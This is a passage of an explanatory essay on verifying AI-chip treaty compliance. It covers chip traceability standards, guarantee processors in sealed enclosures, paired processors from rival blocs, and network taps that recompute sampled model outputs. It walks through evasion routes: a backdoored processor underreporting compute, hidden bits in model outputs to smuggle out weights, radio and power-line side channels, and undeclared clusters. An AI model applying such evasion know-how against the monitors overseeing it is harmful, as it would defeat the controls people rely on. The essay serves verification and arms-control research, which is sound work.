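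The manufacturer would have to make the planted chips, which, according to the notes, could open a new route for attack. It would be safer to plant the changes in the design file that each laboratory receives, as Moos did in the blind test with Puschner's team, because nobody would have to manufacture a malicious chip. An honest examiner would report the mismatch between the file and the chip.

Planting chips to test a laboratory can produce two ambiguous results, and the participants did not resolve either. If the laboratory misses a planted chip, it may be incompetent or corrupt. If it raises an alarm about a chip that nobody planted, it may have found a real Trojan or invented one. The participants suggested doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount. For an AI chip, observers from both governments and a third country could watch the work and take their own copies of the raw images.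 The laboratory could cut out the security block first so that the observers see little of the compute circuits.

They also considered letting whistleblowers who put down a deposit name chips for examination. The deposit would discourage frivolous claims. Random sampling would probably miss ten altered chips in a million, but an engineer who knows the wafer number could identify them. However, the engineer may not be able to afford the deposit, and naming a wafer that few people handled could reveal who the whistleblower is. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively ready to use, but say how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

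The notes state, "We did not arrive at a protocol." The later essay from Flashbots describes a procedure in which sellers, examiners and buyers all register, chips are randomly assigned to examiners, a second examiner checks every alarm, and some chips that passed are examined again. Re-examination is possible only if the first examination leaves the chip intact, so the procedure assumes a non-destructive method good enough to find Trojans. The essay also doesn't specify what should happen once two examiners agree that a chip is bad. Nobody has published a complete procedure for delayering, the method that currently finds the most Trojans.

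### Identity records and standards in 2026

The industry already keeps much of the information that a register of chips would need. According to Semiconductor Engineering, leading chip designers have run their own tracking systems for years to improve yield and reliability. nacicankaya infers that TSMC has archived the numbers on every chip it has made, which is likely but unconfirmed.

The records are often weakest at packaging. A standard called E142 links each piece of silicon to its position on the wafer and its place in the finished package. An inspector would need that link for each of Blackwell's two compute chips. Packaging companies have been slow to adopt E142 because their profit margins are thin, though some are now losing business without it.

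The trade association SEMI publishes E142 and several related standards. *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23) gives each device an identifier that companies can use from manufacture to the final system. T25 (SEMI, 2024) adds a blockchain, a shared record that is hard for any one company to rewrite. But T25 covers only what happens after production at the chip factory, so it would not reveal a swap inside the plant. A committee in Tokyo passed a revision in March 2026 (SEMI, 2026). A newer standard, T26, describes a similar record for the whole electronics supply chain. SEMI (2025) reports that members still need better ways to share data without exposing trade secrets.

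NIST published its own framework on 9 September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can link their records cryptographically and disclose only selected parts. The framework is meant for manufacturers of all kinds. The accompanying software was still under review when NIST announced the release in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

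A working system for chips is further off. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi's *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* reports that companies at the January 2026 workshop on tracing chips agreed that none could solve the problem alone. But few wanted to replace their own systems or reveal proprietary data, and they had no agreed way to share the cost. NIST planned to start on a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. SEMI has a separate project to build an international system of chip identities, but its first task is still to agree on what the system should do.

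Most of this work is about counterfeits, faulty parts and theft. The Semiconductor Industry Association says tracking chips cannot reliably prevent or detect tampering by a skilled adversary. But tracking can supply the list from which a verifier draws its sample, and this can start before the standards are ready. In case (a), the Commerce Department could ask TSMC now to publish a fingerprint of its records for each batch of Nvidia chips. nacicankaya estimates this would cost practically nothing, and a list TSMC committed to before any dispute would be much harder to challenge later.

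## Placing the check in a separate device

The methods described so far are all meant to establish that an accelerator's own security block works as designed. Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods will succeed soon. In July 2025, they judged that the security features in that generation of AI chips and the next were unlikely to be robust.

Untrusted suppliers are part of the problem, especially in case (b). Protective measures can also slow a chip down or delay its release, and a company that wanted a better security block might have to change the schedule or the suppliers of the whole accelerator. Mistakes are expensive because a flaw in finished silicon usually cannot be repaired. By one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

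Their judgement is a forecast based on the industry's mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable features, while iPhones have become much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. A separate device is not automatically safer. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security component. But the designer of a separate device can put security first without changing the accelerator. The drawback is that the device has to infer from the outside what the accelerator is doing.

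### A guarantee processor sealed in with the chip

The nearest place for a separate device is inside a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a guarantee processor between the chip and the outside world, so that data and instructions pass through it in both directions. If an agreement capped the number of operations used to train a model, the guarantee processors across a cluster could add up their counts and sign a statement that the total stayed under the cap, without revealing the total. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the keys. The same circuit could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses on it.

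*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several positions for the processor. A processor built into the accelerator chip could monitor almost everything, but the same foundry would make both. A processor on a replaceable network card could come from another manufacturer, and installers could add it to existing servers, but it could monitor less. A modern card carries up to 100 gigabytes a second to the rest of the data centre, while an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory. The card can request direct reads of that memory, but the data passes through other components, where a skilled attacker might forge it.

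The verifier still has to trust whoever makes the guarantee processor and the enclosure. But it doesn't need to trust the accelerator's foundry nearly as much, because the processor can treat the accelerator as a closed box and check what goes in and out. Someone could still divert bare accelerators before the processors are attached. That would be harder if the same masks printed both.

The processor is also much smaller, so there is less to examine. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of Blackwell's 192 compute units. Blackwell has about 1,600 square millimetres of compute silicon, so if area scales with computing power, the processor would need a little over 8 square millimetres on the same manufacturing process. An older process would require more area, but its larger features are quicker to image. A processor that only counted and signed could be far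 smaller.

The enclosure may be harder to get right than the processor. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping probes out. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available. If an agreement relies on inspections, a simpler enclosure that only shows whether someone has opened it could be enough.

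They estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, measured from when the manufacturer started work. That delay is a strong argument for a version that installers can add later.

### Two processors from rival blocs

If there were only one guarantee processor, the United States and China would still have to agree on who makes it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ.

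Suppose an agreement allows a cluster in Shanghai 1,000 units of training a day, and a Huawei accelerator in that cluster sits beside one American and one Chinese processor. The Chinese government wants to run 10,000 units a day, so it has hidden a backdoor in the Chinese processor that makes it report a tenth of the true count after receiving a secret number.

1. The operator sends the secret number and starts the large job.
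2. The instructions pass through both processors. The American one counts 10,000 units and the Chinese one reports 1,000.
3. A small circuit, the comparator, finds that the reports differ. It releases neither and locks the accelerator.
4. The missing report alerts American inspectors, who ask to examine the device.

The backdoor has gained Beijing nothing, so its next target would be the comparator. If each processor condenses its report into a 256-bit fingerprint, a bare comparator needs only about 500 logic gates. Each side already trusts its own processor, so this circuit is the main logic that both have to examine. But it needs an enclosure that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures made by different blocs. The enclosure also has to protect the wires leading into the processors. If Beijing could feed the American processor a small job while the accelerator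 ran the large one, both processors would report 1,000.

Beijing could also alter the accelerator, which SMIC makes. If one documented instruction secretly set off ten times the expected work, both processors would count it once and report the same wrong total. A power meter might catch this because the extra work uses extra electricity. The processors would probably also give the same wrong answer if both ran the same faulty firmware.

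Requiring the outputs to match also protects China, because the American processor sees Chinese training data and the comparator stops it from sending out anything the Chinese processor did not also produce. However, an American processor could sabotage China by deliberately giving wrong answers, which would lock every accelerator beside it. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and a majority vote, which would stop one processor from locking the device but allow two colluding makers to approve a false report. If the agreement relies on inspections, reporting a mismatch and leaving the accelerator running would be simpler.

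In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplication raises overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost. For 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, the extra 5 percent would be $150 million. The device would also suit Japan and Brazil in case (c) if they believed the United States and China would not collude, but China would have to agree to install it.

### Network taps and recomputed samples

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so the check can move out of the server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a full inspection system built around such taps. Naci Cankaya, who also wrote the proposal about TSMC's chip records, published this working draft in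 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

In case (b), the system would handle a request to a chatbot in a Chinese data centre like this:

1. An American tap computes fingerprints of the passing traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the American side. The data centre keeps the data.
2. Later, the American side picks some fingerprints at random. The data centre has to bring the matching data to a guarded room on its own site.
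3. Computers in the room reconstruct the request, run the declared model again and check that it gives the same answer.
4. The room holds three sets of computers, trusted by China, the United States and a third party respectively. A verdict leaves only if all three agree.

If the data centre cannot produce data that match a fingerprint, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or something broke, and an investigation follows. The sampling arithmetic for chips also applies here, so 299 random challenges would probably expose a data centre that falsified 1 percent of its records, without destroying any accelerators.

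China does not have to trust the American tap, because it can check everything the tap sends out. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the data centre its own copy of the signal. The data centre recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. A Chinese device then retransmits the signal with fresh timing, so the tap cannot hide a message in the timing of its pulses. Another splitter lets the American side confirm that the fingerprints are unchanged. Inspectors from both sides must examine the splitters, the cabling and other simple optical parts, and a microscope is enough for the splitters.

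Each side still needs a manufacturer it trusts for its own electronics. An accredited American plant would suit Washington, because Beijing does not have to trust the electronics made there. The machines that recompute the work can include ordinary accelerators that nobody trusts. A small trusted computer gives these accelerators the inputs but not the data centre's declared answer, so they cannot copy it.

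These taps capture requests, answers and files, but not the calculations inside the data centre. An undeclared job could run unnoticed until someone tried to send its results out. Training is harder to check than chatbot traffic because accelerators exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle that internal traffic. A tap also stays in the building when someone removes an accelerator, so it cannot replace the location check in case (a).

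### Whether rivals can do without a chip they both trust

Cankaya claims that this system needs no mutually trusted chips and advises researchers to put little effort into making them. Experience in arms control supports this advice, since researchers there spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust and, according to Cankaya, failed with all but extremely simple chips.

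One objection is that a separate device could not keep up with the traffic. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, and the paper's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times less. Cankaya and colleagues reply that researchers built a device in 2020 that removes hidden messages from traffic at the full 100 gigabits a second. Faster links inside the data centre remain an open problem. Cankaya suggests randomly sampling the light they carry, but engineers still have to show that splitters work reliably at those speeds.

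A model's answers can also carry hidden messages. Accelerators may round numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a checker may have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of one). If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

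Their main remedy is to repeat the computation exactly. If the data centre records its software versions, batch sizes and other settings, a checker can reproduce the rounding. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. But every later update has to keep the results exactly reproducible, and training involves many more components than answering requests.

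A data centre could also send results by radio or through its power lines, where there is no tap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, with parts costing an estimated 1 percent of the cluster's price or less. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be kept below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The guarded room needs stricter protection, because American computers handle Chinese secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

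A separate device doesn't help with a data centre that nobody has declared. Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't cover hidden computing, so the design depends on other ways of tracking chips. The AI Futures Project, which backs a proposed US–China agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent could still be dangerous. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in about a year, and 1.5 percent of those would be 90,000, nearly enough for a secret cluster of 100,000 if one government held them all. A lock sealed in with the accelerator would keep working in a hidden building, which is a good reason to want one even if taps cover every declared site.

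Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months from existing parts, but this conflicts with each side's need for chips it can trust. A tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says that securing such a processor's supply chain takes years, even for one government's own use. The proposed solution is to use several simple devices from different suppliers and compare their results. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in the same way, though nobody has tested this arrangement against a capable attacker.

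The claim is therefore plausible for declared chatbot traffic if both sides guard the building and each has a supplier it trusts. For training, it depends on taps and software that do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

### Prototypes and designs at the end of 2026

| Device | What exists | What is only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures an accelerator's power use | A processor that controls the accelerator's data path |
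| Sealed enclosure | Commercial enclosures for small cryptographic devices | An enclosure for AI accelerators that withstands states |
| Two processors from rival blocs | No published prototype | The whole device, including the comparator |
| Network tap | Commercial taps, and the 2020 device that cleans traffic | The tap that both sides can check, tested only in simulation |
| Recomputation | Software that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model | The guarded room with three sets of computers |

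Commercial taps are already common. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their tap in a few months.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the guarded room, by letting a data centre prove that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the model. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 299 proofs would take about 67 hours. However, frontier models are much larger, and such proofs do not yet reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding.

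The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, cites a 2026 progress report by Amodo Design, a hardware company developing taps and recomputation. Of the 17 engineering tasks the approach needs, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Astral Codex Ten wrote in July 2026 that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, though its author had recommended grants to groups building it. With only four tasks active, even two years looks optimistic.
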